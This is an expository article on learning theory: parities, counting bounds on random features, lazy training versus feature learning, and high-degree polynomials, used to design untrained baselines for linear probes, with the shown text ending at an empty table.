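# Functions that random features cannot efficiently represent, and their use as probe targets

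## Random features, lazy training and probes

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the output fits the data. Even before training, when the weights are random, the network turns each input into a large set of nonlinear quantities called random features. A linear formula fitted to these features can predict a surprising range of labels, but some functions are hard to fit this way. The best-known examples are parities, which depend on whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are on. Others include high-degree polynomials and certain functions that depend on the input only along one hidden direction. A network can learn many of these functions if its internal weights are trained.

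Researchers often study a trained network by fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts some label from the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce for each input. The network stays frozen while the probe is fitted. Many researchers treat a probe's success as a sign that the network represents the label. If the probe would have done equally well on an untrained network, its success is weak evidence about the effect of training. A label that a linear probe cannot predict from random features looks like a stricter test.

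### A probe that succeeds without training

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, built a simulation in which every quantity is known. Each data point is generated from a pair of hidden coordinates z, drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed random map turns z into 256 numbers of the form cos(w·z + b). The map is so nonlinear that a linear function of z explains only about a quarter of the variance in these numbers. A two-layer network of width h receives only these numbers as input, and its h outputs are the probe's features.

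The researchers varied h from 4 to 1,024, fitted the probe on 8,000 points and tested it on 2,000. They scored it by R², the share of the label's variance that it explains, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the label's variance. A predictor that always outputs the label's average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best linear predictor on the full input distribution always scores between 0 and 1, but a probe fitted to one set of data can score below 0 on another. In a different experiment by the same group, a probe fitted on one drawing style and tested on another without rescaling scored −58.8.

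With random weights, the probe's R² rises smoothly with width and is close to 1 at about 100 units. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architecture for 2,000 steps to output the coordinates through a linear readout. At width 1,024, the trained and untrained networks both reach an R² of 1.000.

Regressing the features on the coordinates does separate the trained and untrained networks. Reverse R² is the share of the features' total variance that a linear function of the coordinates explains. It is about 0.2 for the untrained network at large widths, 0.78 for the trained network at width 1,024, and 0.99 if training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues propose that a readout needs large weights to pick up a direction in which the features barely vary, so the penalty pushes the coordinates into the directions of greatest variance. With weight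 decay, two directions hold 99.6 percent of the variance, and the data form a stretched copy of the original square on a flat plane. In the untrained network, the top two directions hold about 25 percent, and the square bends into a saddle. The probe succeeds on both networks because the bending does not affect its predictions.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the features consist of k coordinates with variance 1 and M further quantities with variance s², uncorrelated with the coordinates and with one another. A probe can read the coordinates directly from the features, so the ordinary R² is 1, while reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). With two coordinates and 98 further quantities of variance 1, reverse R² is 0.02.

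Reverse R² is not a reliable general detector of learning, though. The simulation was a highly favourable case because the coordinates were the training target. The same researchers also tested DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. On synthetic scenes of people and animals, reverse R² for the objects' positions was 0.19 for the trained model and 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. On dSprites, a set of images of single shapes against a plain background, reverse R² was 0.09 for the trained model and 0.61 for the random one, even though an ordinary probe did better on the trained model. Position and size already account for much of the pixel variation in such simple images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. Reverse R² measures how much of the variation in a representation a set of factors accounts for, and training is only one of the things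 that can increase that share.

### The untrained baseline

A more direct control is the untrained baseline, which is the same probe's score on the same architecture with random weights. This baseline can be very high on real data. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from particle detectors, in which each event is a cloud of points in space, each with an electric charge. One task was to tell apart protons of two energies and an alpha particle. A linear probe on a random-weight PointNet, an architecture that applies one small network to every point and then takes the maximum over points, reached an accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.543 for always guessing the most common class. Training that network on a simpler version of the task could therefore add at most 0.002.

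The baseline varies considerably with the architecture. On the task of distinguishing three particle tracks from four, the random PointNet scored 0.872, while a random convolutional network scored 0.521, barely above the 0.517 from guessing. Wheeler and colleagues report that in all 16 of their linear-probe comparisons, going from guessing to random features improved the score more than going from random features to trained ones. They used macro-F1 for these comparisons, a score averaged over classes that heavily penalizes a constant guess. When measured by accuracy, the convolutional network on the track-counting task shows the opposite pattern, with random weights adding 0.003 and training on data from another experiment adding a further 0.106.

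The probe's settings also affect the baseline. Random features often vary less than trained ones, so a fixed penalty on the probe's weights puts them at a disadvantage. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random DINOv3 baseline for the objects' positions rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while the trained model's score rose from 0.88 to 0.91. A low untrained baseline may therefore reflect a badly tuned probe, so one such baseline is weak support for the claim that a probe cannot recover a label from random features. The theorems provide stronger support because they cover every readout within stated limits.

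### What random features can fit

The standard random-feature model is

f(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the units i of one hidden layer. The input is x, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ and offsets bᵢ take random values and keep them, and training sets only the output weights uᵢ. As Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, recount, the method entered machine learning as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, and as a heuristic it goes back to the random connections in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s. Fitting it is as easy as fitting any linear model. But the features are in place before the first label arrives, so nothing about the label can shape them.

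With enough features the model can still approximate very complicated functions. Kutluozen and colleagues give a sufficient number for recovering k coordinates with total mean squared error at most ε and with probability at least 1 − δ. It is

kK²B²/(εδ).

Here K bounds the size of each feature, and B bounds the size of the coefficients needed to write each coordinate exactly as an average over all the features that the random draw could produce. The positions in the simulation vary smoothly, need modest coefficients and can be recovered from about a hundred units. The formula gives no useful guarantee for a label whose B grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

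That alone does not prove that such a label is hard, since the formula gives a sufficient number of features and fewer might be enough. Proving hardness requires a lower bound. The strongest results of this kind are separations, which prove that one class of models needs far more features, samples or time than another for the same target. In this field, "cannot" nearly always means "cannot without an enormous number of features or very large output weights".

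### Lazy training and kernel methods

These limits can also apply to networks whose weights are all trained, because such a network can still behave as a linear model on fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training. The weights move so little that a first-order approximation around their starting values describes the network throughout training.

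Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the approximation for a network with one hidden layer. Leaving out offsets and scaling factors, and writing Δuᵢ and Δwᵢ for the changes that training makes, it is

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ Δuᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) + Σ uᵢ (Δwᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x),

where f₀ is the network at the start and σ′ the derivative of σ. Every uᵢ and wᵢ on the right keeps its starting value. The unknowns are the changes, and they enter linearly. The first sum is the random-feature model again, with N features for N hidden units. The second adds one feature for each connection between an input and a hidden unit, another Nd for d inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the same distinction, in which lazy training can draw on a richer set of features than the plain random-feature model but the set stays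 fixed. When training does change the internal weights enough to produce features that the starting network lacked, the usual name is feature learning.

Chizat and colleagues attribute lazy training to the scale of a model's output. When the output is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only slightly to fit the data. If the output starts at zero, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks at the same rate. Very wide networks, with which lazy training is often associated, enter this regime when the usual scaling of their outputs has the same effect. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse once made lazy, which suggests that lazy training is a poor account of what such networks normally do.

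Kernel methods are also linear models on fixed features. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their feature vectors. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training examples. Because the computation uses only these similarities, the list of features can be infinite. For N random features, the kernel is the average of σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) over the hidden units, and it converges to a fixed function as N grows. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) treats the random-feature model both as a finite approximation to a kernel method and as a simplified lazy network in which only the output weights train.

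A proof about arbitrary fixed features applies to many methods, including random features and lazy networks of the size it specifies. A bound on the number of features is of no use when there are infinitely many, so theorems about kernel methods instead limit the size of the coefficients or the number of training examples.

### Parities and degree

The cleanest examples of labels that are hard for random features are functions of bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. A parity is the product of a chosen set of these bits. The parity of two bits is −1 exactly when they differ, so it is their exclusive or (XOR). If the set contains k of the n input bits and k is small compared with n, the label is a sparse parity.

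The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, counting the constant 1 as the parity of the empty set. No bit is raised to a higher power in the sum, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. The weight on a parity is the average, over all inputs, of the parity times the function. Different parities are uncorrelated when the bits are independent and fair.

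Take the majority of three bits, which is +1 if at least two of them are +1 and −1 otherwise. Its expansion is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three bits are +1, the terms add up to 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If only x₃ is −1, the majority is still +1, and the terms add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest parity that has a nonzero weight, so majority has degree 3. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses the same definition.

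How hard a label is to predict depends on how much of the function's variance is at high degree, not just on its degree. Each parity's squared weight is its share of the variance, here a quarter for each of the four terms. A linear predictor on the raw bits captures the three single-bit terms and reaches an R² of 0.75. The parity x₁x₂x₃ also has degree 3, but all of its variance is at that degree. The best linear and quadratic predictors on the raw bits both have an R² of 0, since any two of the three bits give no information about the parity.

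Parity on three bits is easy for random features to fit, because there are only eight possible inputs and eight linearly independent features can fit any labels on them. As the number of bits n grows, using 2ⁿ features becomes impractical, and a counting bound limits how many different parities one smaller fixed set of features can fit.

### From a hard label to a claim about learning

If a linear probe can predict a label from a trained network's activations but not from random features, training arguably created a representation of that label. A probe on a frozen network is a linear model on fixed features, as is a random features model. Suppose a theorem rules out success for a given number of random features, with output weights of a given size, on a given input distribution. If a probe within those limits succeeds on the trained network, the network's activations are not a typical draw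 of random features, and training is the obvious cause of the difference.

When the theorem's conditions match the experiment, which in practice they often do only loosely, a successful probe shows that training made the label easy to read out. The usual claim is stronger, that the network learned to represent this particular label. There are three other possible explanations, and each needs its own controls. The probe may have computed the label itself, if it had enough examples and enough features of the kind any network would provide. The label may correlate with something simple in the data used, in which case the probe can succeed by predicting the simple thing, and the theorem about the hard label doesn't apply. Or the network may have learned other features and mixed them generically. For example, the parity of six input bits is the product of the parities of its two halves. Once training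 has produced those two parities, a random mixture of them supplies the product, along with many other combinations that the network doesn't need.

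## Sparse parity

A fixed set of features can fit a particular parity perfectly if that parity is one of the features, but it cannot fit very many parities at once. Parities of independent fair bits are uncorrelated with one another, so the number of parities that linear combinations of the features can fit well is limited by the number of features. This limit applies to random features of every kind. Networks with trained internal weights can get past it, but the number of training examples and steps they need grows quickly with the number of bits in the parity.

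### The counting bound

Let x be a string of n independent fair bits, and let a layer with fixed weights supply N features of x. The best linear readout for a label is the label's projection onto the space of functions that the features span. Pick functions e₁, …, eᵣ in this space, with r at most N, such that every function in the space is a combination of them, each has an average square of 1, and the product of any two averages 0. Write χ_S for the parity of the bits in a set S. Then

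R²(S) = E[χ_S e₁]² + … + E[χ_S eᵣ]²,

where E is the average over all inputs. Each term on the right is the squared weight on χ_S in the expansion of one eⱼ as a sum of parities. For a single eⱼ, the squared weights on all 2ⁿ parities add up to its average square, which is 1. Adding up R²(S) over all sets S therefore gives

Σ R²(S) = r ≤ N.

A constant term in the readout does not raise this total for parities of at least one bit, because a constant is uncorrelated with all of them. The total reaches N if the features are N different parities, in which case R² is 1 for those parities and 0 for all the others.

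The total does not limit the R² of any particular parity, but random weights usually supply the missing condition. The usual distributions treat all input coordinates alike, in the sense that renumbering the coordinates leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. The expected R² over the draw of the weights is then the same for every set of k bits. Writing C(n, k) for the number of such sets,

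expected R² ≤ N / C(n, k).

The table below lists the ceilings for 50 input bits. The last column is for a lazy network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which has 1,000 + 1,000 × 50 = 51,000 features.

| Bits in the parity | Number of such parities | Ceiling on expected R², 1,000 random features | Ceiling on expected R², lazy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.82 | none |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.051 | none |
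| 4 | 230,300 | 0.0043 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 0.00006 | 0.0032 |

An expected R² of 0.5 requires at least 9,800 features for a three-bit parity and about 7.9 million for a six-bit one. The bound is weak for two-bit parities, which limits its use for those that researchers look for in language models.

Because R² is never negative, a small expected value means that few draws of the random features can reach a high R². The probability that 1,000 random features reach an R² of even 0.01 on a given six-bit parity is at most the expected value, 0.00006, divided by 0.01, or about 0.6 percent.

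In a kernel method, the similarities between a new input and the m training inputs act as m features that do not depend on the labels. The same argument therefore limits the average R² over all k-bit parities to m/C(n, k), even if the kernel has infinitely many features. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) use this step in *Approximate is Good Enough* to turn lower bounds on the number of features into lower bounds on the number of examples. The limit also applies to a probe with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights, so the ceiling for such a probe depends on whichever is smaller, the number of features or the number of examples. A probe with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights can pick out a few useful features from a very large collection, so its ceiling depends only on the number of features.

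The symmetry condition can fail in networks with local connections. Suppose each of 1,000 random units receives only three neighbouring bits out of the 50. There are 48 neighbouring triples, so each has about 20 units, which is generally enough to fit any function of three bits. A linear readout then recovers the parity of any neighbouring triple with an R² of 1, although the average R² over all three-bit parities still cannot exceed the ceiling of 0.051. Parities of other neighbouring bits (matched labels) are therefore a fairer comparison here than the ceiling.

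### Approximation and classification accuracy

Older lower bounds for linear methods often counted the features needed to represent every function in a class exactly. A learner needs only a good approximation, and it may use random features. Kamath and colleagues describe a class of 2ⁿ functions for which exact representation needs a number of features exponential in n^(1/4), while random maps with on the order of n⁴/ε features allow classification with an expected error of at most ε. A lower bound on exact representation could therefore greatly exaggerate the limits of random features.

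Their alternative measure is the smallest number of features for which some distribution over feature maps gives an expected loss of at most ε on every function in the class, using the best readout for each draw of the feature map. For squared error and the class of all parities of n fair bits, reaching a given R² on every parity takes at least R² × 2ⁿ features. This is the same counting bound as before, and it holds for output weights of any size.

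An upper bound on R² does not by itself limit classification accuracy. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the readout is the predicted label. Wherever the sign is wrong, the squared error is at least 1, so the error rate is at most 1 − R². A high R² therefore guarantees high accuracy, but accuracy can be perfect even when R² is low. For example, suppose a single feature always has the same sign as the label, with size 1 on most inputs and size 10,000 on one input in 10,000. Its sign classifies every input correctly, yet the best multiple of it has an R² of only 0.0004, because the rare large values dominate the squared error.

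Kamath and colleagues could not rule out that polynomially many random features are enough to classify parities. For the 0/1 loss, which counts misclassified inputs, they prove a lower bound for a much simpler class, the n functions that each return one input bit. The number of features needed for this class grows at least in proportion to n. A bound for parities that grows faster than any polynomial would also prove that circuits with two layers of threshold gates need more than polynomially many gates for an explicit function, which is a long-standing open problem. The best lower bound they could cite for such circuits was about n^1.5.

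Limiting the size of the output weights gives a partial substitute. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is 0 only if the prediction f(x) has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1. A readout that always outputs 0 has a hinge loss of 1. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) consider D features whose vector has length at most 1 on every input, and output weights whose vector has length at most B. They show that if DB² is less than ε²C(n, k), the hinge loss exceeds 1 − ε on at least one k-bit parity. For example, with 1,000 features and six-bit parities of 50 bits, output weights of length below 12.6 cannot bring the loss down to 0.9 on every parity. Kamath and colleagues left open whether a similar bound on the number of features holds for the hinge loss when the weights are unrestricted.

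A classifier with very large weights or very small margins therefore remains possible in theory. It would depend on tiny differences between activations, and fitting a probe to limited data may well not find it. A probe experiment that reports accuracy still needs a measured baseline from an untrained network, even when the ceiling on R² is very low.

### Finding the relevant bits

The hard part of learning a sparse parity is finding the k relevant bits. Once they are known, a small network can compute their parity, which depends only on their sum. The sum takes k + 1 values, so a hidden layer of k ReLU units is enough.

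Forty labelled examples are almost always enough to identify the right six-bit parity. A wrong parity agrees with the label on a random example with probability 1/2, so the chance that any wrong candidate among the 15,890,700 fits all 40 examples is about 1 in 70,000. If the labels are clean, there is also a fast algorithm for finding the right one. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) notes that Gaussian elimination solves these equations easily. If a small fraction of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that the time needed grows as n raised to a multiple of k.

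Gradient descent uses averages over examples, and for parities of fair bits these averages don't distinguish a nearly correct guess from an entirely wrong one. A guess with five of the six correct bits has a correlation of 0 with the label, as does a guess with none of them. The standard model of such methods is statistical query learning, in which the learner receives only noisy averages of functions of the data. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of nᵏ queries in this model.

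Training the internal weights does not make every parity learnable. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent with large batches and limited gradient precision cannot learn a parity in polynomial time if both k and n − k grow with n. Sparse parities are easier for trained networks because k stays fixed as n grows. The theorems on how networks learn them differ mainly in the source of the gradient's first information about the relevant bits.

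### Inputs that give the bits away

One approach changes the input distribution. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) use parities of an odd number k of bits and draw each example from one of two distributions with equal probability. In the first, all bits are independent and fair. In the second, the k relevant bits are all equal, either all +1 or all −1, while the rest remain random. The product of an odd number of equal bits is the bit itself, so every relevant bit equals the label on these examples. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has correlation 1/2 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has correlation 0.

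The first gradient step uses these correlations. The network has one hidden layer, and its units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is 0. For a hidden unit with output weight u, the step changes the weight on input bit j in proportion to u times the average of the label times xⱼ over the inputs on which the unit responds. In many units this average is large for the relevant bits and close to 0 for the others. Daniely and Malach set the first step's weight decay to exactly cancel the initial weights, leaving only the gradient. A fraction of the units, of order at least 1/√k, then respond to approximately the sum of the relevant bits, with slopes that vary because their output weights vary. A linear combination of these units gives the parity, and the remaining steps mostly fit the output weights.

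They also prove that fixed features do poorly on the same distribution. For N features with values between −1 and 1, output weights of length at most B, and k at most n/16, the hinge loss on some k-bit parity is at least

1/2 − √N·B / (2ᵏ√2).

Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with k to bring the loss well below 1/2. The bound starts from 1/2 rather than 1 because the half of the data with equal bits is easy to fit.

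The theorem for trained networks covers only very large problems. It requires k to be at most about the tenth root of n, and its error bound for a network with 2q hidden units includes the terms k⁸/√q and qk/√n. Ignoring constants, for k = 3 both terms fall below 1 only when q exceeds 43 million and n exceeds 10¹⁶. The proof establishes that a separation exists and shows how the first training step finds the bits, but it gives no useful estimate of the width a real network needs.

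The altered inputs also make the label easier for a linear probe to predict. On fair bits, the raw inputs predict a three-bit parity with an R² of 0. On Daniely and Malach's distribution, the best linear predictor is the sum of the three relevant bits divided by 4, and its R² is 3/8. For general k, the R² is k/(2(k + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as k grows. Since the label is the same function in both cases, whether random features can predict a parity depends on the input distribution.

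### When lazy training keeps a small advantage

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) ask whether gradient descent always needs such a hint, meaning one that the network's linear approximation at the start of training (its lazy version) could also use. With labels of +1 and −1, predicting 0 everywhere gives a loss, defined as half the squared error, of 0.5. A predictor's advantage is how far its loss falls below 0.5, and for a balanced label the best advantage is half of R².

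The first example is a parity of k bits with a weak hint about which bits are relevant. With probability 1 − α, all the bits are fair. With probability α, each bit is independently +1 with probability 3/4, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, whose average in the biased case is (1/2)^(k−1). Multiplying the label by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, whose average in the biased case is (1/2)^(k+1). The relevant bits are therefore four times as correlated with the label as the irrelevant ones.

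A specially designed network learns this problem in one step. It has one trainable weight per input, starting at 0. With the step size that Malach and colleagues choose, the weights move to about 4/n for relevant bits and 1/n for irrelevant ones, and errors in the gradient shift each weight by at most 1/n. A fixed part of the network then outputs the parity of all bits whose weights are at least 3/n, and the loss falls to 0. The fixed part does much of the work here, since it already contains the machinery for multiplying selected bits. Any set of p fixed features, by contrast, has an advantage of at most

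α/2 + p/(2C(n, k))

on some parity in the family. The second term is the counting bound, and the first comes from the biased inputs. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the second term vanishes for every polynomial number of features, and α can make the first as small as any chosen polynomial rate.

An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units behaved similarly in their experiment, where the target was a seven-bit parity over 128 input bits. There are about 94.5 billion such parities, so the counting term for the lazy version, which has roughly 16,600 features, is less than one ten-millionth. They repeated the runs 20 times, and training succeeded with positive values of α, although no kernel with that many features can do much better than a constant guess.

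Malach and colleagues then prove that the lazy model must have some advantage if the network's output starts at 0 on every input. The proof allows an error of up to τ in each gradient estimate. If the true gradient at the start were smaller than τ, the estimate could be 0, and training might never move. Training can therefore succeed under every allowed error only if the initial gradient is at least τ. Near the start, the lazy model agrees with the network, so a small step along this gradient also improves the lazy model. For squared error, the advantage is at least τ²/(2C²), where C bounds the size of the output and its derivatives.

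This guaranteed advantage can be far too small to notice. The error of a gradient estimated from m examples is about C/√m, so the guaranteed advantage is roughly 1/(2m), or about 0.0000005 with a million examples. An untrained baseline could easily appear to be at chance in an experiment, on a label that gradient descent learns, without contradicting the theorem.

The lazy version's advantage can disappear if the network's output does not start at 0. In a second problem, called leaky parities, most examples consist of fair bits with a parity label. With probability α, the input is instead a fixed string with +1 on the relevant bits and −1 on the others, and the label is a coin toss. No bit correlates with the label, but the averages of the bits show which ones are relevant. If a network starts with an output of −1 on every input, the first training step pushes its output up, which raises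 the weights on the relevant bits more than the others. After that step, its loss is at most α. The lazy version has an advantage of exactly 0, and any kernel fixed without knowledge of the input distribution needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to do noticeably better. This condition is needed because a designer who knew the averages could build the right parity into the kernel. A similar requirement, that a method work under every input distribution, also applies to disjunctions of conjunctions.

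### Learning from fair bits

When all the bits are fair, neither the labels' correlations with single bits nor the averages of the inputs reveal which bits are relevant. Barak and colleagues show that a gradient can still identify them, because a hidden unit is a nonlinear function and so contains parities of several degrees.

Consider a single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, and a loss equal to minus the label times the output. A gradient step changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average of

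χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + xₙ > 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If i is relevant, the product χ_S·xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 bits. If i is irrelevant, it is a parity of k + 1 bits. The last factor is (1 + majority)/2, so the size of the step depends on the weights of these parities in the expansion of the majority function.

For five bits, that expansion has a coefficient of 3/8 on each single bit, −1/8 on each three-bit parity and 3/8 on the parity of all five. If the target is x₁x₂, the average is 3/16 for each of the two relevant bits and −1/16 for each of the other three. One step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label.

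The difference between relevant and irrelevant bits, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For 50 bits, ignoring constants, that is 50 examples when k = 2, 125,000 when k = 4 and 312.5 million when k = 6. Abbe and colleagues cite later proofs that ordinary two-layer networks learn sparse parities with about n^(k−1) examples. For two-bit parities, a width that grows only logarithmically with n is enough. Both results match the statistical query lower bounds.

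Barak and colleagues use the gap to prove a full convergence theorem for a two-layer ReLU network with the hinge loss, an even k, an odd n and a specific starting distribution of +1 and −1 weights. The required width is on the order of 2ᵏ·k·log(k/ε), where ε is the final loss, so for a fixed k it does not grow with n. By the counting bound, the number of random features needed grows as nᵏ. The trained network needs nᵏ·log(n/ε) examples in each batch, up to constants. For a parity of six out of 50 bits, nᵏ alone is more than 15 billion.

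Their experiments used much smaller batches, of 1 to 1,024 examples. They trained 15 network configurations, including two-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, on parities of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at each step. They also tried three losses and three distributions for the starting weights. For every combination of these settings, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. This criterion was lenient, since only 5 of 25 runs had to succeed. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also succeeded, but it needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimizer.

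The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent increased on larger problems, so results from these small cases may not hold for large ones.

In most of these runs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell quickly. The evidence is against the network searching at random until it hits the right bits, though such a search could produce a similar curve. In a million runs on a small problem, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed within its first few tries. Convergence times depended mostly on the starting weights and little on the particular examples. The largest change in any weight also rose steadily while the error was flat, and this rise distinguished training on a parity from training on random labels.

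A simplified network shows how steady growth can leave the error flat. It multiplies k linear functions, each of which receives its own block of n/k inputs with exactly one relevant bit. With the same loss as before, the average gradient is 0 for every irrelevant weight. For a relevant weight, the growth rate equals the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones grow together, and for k = 3 each follows

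dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight grows without limit as t approaches 1, but it reaches 2 only after half of this time and 10 only after nine tenths. The irrelevant weights remain at 1 and act as noise. With 1,000 inputs in each block, a tenfold increase in the relevant weights, from 1 to 10, lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, to about 49.2 percent. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more bits, the share of training time with an error above 49 percent approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

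Extra width helped less than it would in a random search, where each added unit would be another chance to find the relevant bits. On parities of three bits out of 40, the time needed to learn the parity levelled off as networks got wider. With a fixed training set much smaller than nᵏ, networks with weight decay often fitted all their training examples long before they did better than chance on new ones, a delay known as grokking. A network with no training error may therefore not have found the relevant bits, so a probe for the parity should use inputs outside the training set. Checkpoints from different stages of training can also give very different results.

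### The parity of all n bits

The counting bound is useful only when there are many parities of the same size. There is only one parity of all n bits, so for k = n the ceiling is N/1, which is no restriction. With 50 bits, there are 50 parities of 49 bits, compared with 19,600 parities of three bits.

Random features can recover the full parity if their weights are +1 and −1. Each term wᵢxᵢ in the sum w·x is then +1 or −1. If m of the n terms are −1, the sum is n − 2m and the product of the terms is (−1)ᵐ, so the sum determines the product. This product equals the full parity of x times the product of the weights. Since the weights are fixed, the sum also determines the parity.

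For n = 4, the sum w·x can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the product of the terms wᵢxᵢ is +1, −1, +1, −1 or +1, respectively. Take w = (+1, −1, +1, +1), whose entries multiply to −1, and x = (+1, +1, −1, +1). Two of the four terms are −1, so w·x = 0 and the product of the terms is +1. Multiplying this by the product of w's entries gives −1, the parity of x.

A readout can combine many such units without knowing x. There are 16 weight vectors of length 4 with entries +1 and −1. Giving each one a ReLU unit and adding up their outputs with the right signs yields

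x₁x₂x₃x₄ = −¼ Σ (w₁w₂w₃w₄) ReLU(w·x),

where the sum runs over all 16 vectors. If every bit is +1, for example, the vector with w·x = 4 contributes 4, the four vectors with w·x = 2 contribute −8 in total, and the others contribute nothing. The sum is −4, and the formula gives 1.

For larger n there are too many weight vectors to list, but a modest random sample is enough. Abbe and colleagues prove that after one gradient step on the output weights alone, the network classifies every input correctly with high probability, if it has order n⁴ ReLU units and suitable offsets. With a ReLU clipped at 5, order n² units are enough. Since the internal weights do not change, this is a random-feature method. They prove a similar result for parities that omit a fixed number a of the bits, where the number of units needed is polynomial in n with an exponent that grows with a.

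This success depends on the starting weights. With Gaussian weights, flipping a bit changes w·x by a different amount for each bit, which destroys the regular alternation of signs. Abbe and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network then beats chance by at most an exponentially small amount on any parity of at least half the bits. The result holds even if all the weights are trained, and for any number of units and steps that grows more slowly than exponentially in n. It applies to a loss equal to minus the label times the output. The proof compares the average gradient for the parity with the gradient for random labels. At Gaussian starting weights the two are almost identical, so training on the parity proceeds nearly as it would on random labels. This argument works for a single fixed function, whereas counting arguments need a large family of similar targets.

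Abbe and colleagues also studied intermediate cases by adding Gaussian noise to initial weights of +1 and −1. They prove that the full parity stays learnable if the noise's standard deviation is at most order 1/n, and that learning fails if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. In experiments with 50 bits, three hidden layers and the hinge loss, accuracy fell as the noise increased. Some learning still occurred at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but not with larger inputs. Setting half of the +1 and −1 weights to 0 also prevented learning, as did drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

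## High-degree polynomials

Parities are functions of bits, but many labels depend on continuous quantities. Such a label gets harder for random features to fit as its polynomial degree rises, just as a parity gets harder with more bits. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a given number of random features can fit a target's terms up to a certain degree and almost none of the higher-degree ones. This limit weakens when the inputs vary mainly along a few directions. Networks with trained internal weights can fit terms of much higher degree, most efficiently when the target also contains lower-degree terms that lead up to them.

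### Counting polynomials on a sphere

Let the input x be a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so that the average square of each coordinate is 1. Any function of x with finite variance splits uniquely into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, where parts of different degree are uncorrelated. Degree counts powers, so x₁² and x₁x₂ both have degree 2. The function x₁² − 1 is purely quadratic. The cube x₁³ has a linear part as well as a cubic one, and subtracting 3x₁ removes nearly all of the linear part when d is large.

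The number of independent functions that are purely of degree k is

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) · C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

which is close to dᵏ/k! when d is much larger than k. For d = 100 and k = 2, there are 5,050 products of two coordinates, counting squares. One combination of them, the sum of all the squares, is constant on the sphere, which leaves 5,049. For k = 3 the same kind of subtraction takes 171,700 products down to 171,600.

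### The limit on width

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out how well N random features can fit a target on this sphere. The features' weight vectors point in uniformly random directions, and training examples are unlimited, so width is the only constraint. Suppose N is above dᵏ and below dᵏ⁺¹, in each case by a factor of at least some small power of d. As d grows, the best readout then recovers practically all of the target up to degree k and practically nothing above it, so its R² is approximately the share of the target's variance at degree k or lower.

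This holds for any single target that does not depend on the random weights. The error plotted against log N/log d forms a staircase that drops near each whole number. Random features therefore cannot fit a purely cubic target until N approaches d³, and adding features between d² and d³ barely reduces the error.

The theorem describes large d, but the counting bound for parities has a counterpart that holds for any d. Random directions treat all rotations of the input alike, so for every purely degree-k target

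expected R² ≤ N / B(d, k).

The table works this out for 100 inputs and a layer of 5,120 random features.

| Degree | Independent functions | Ceiling on expected R² |
|---|---|---|
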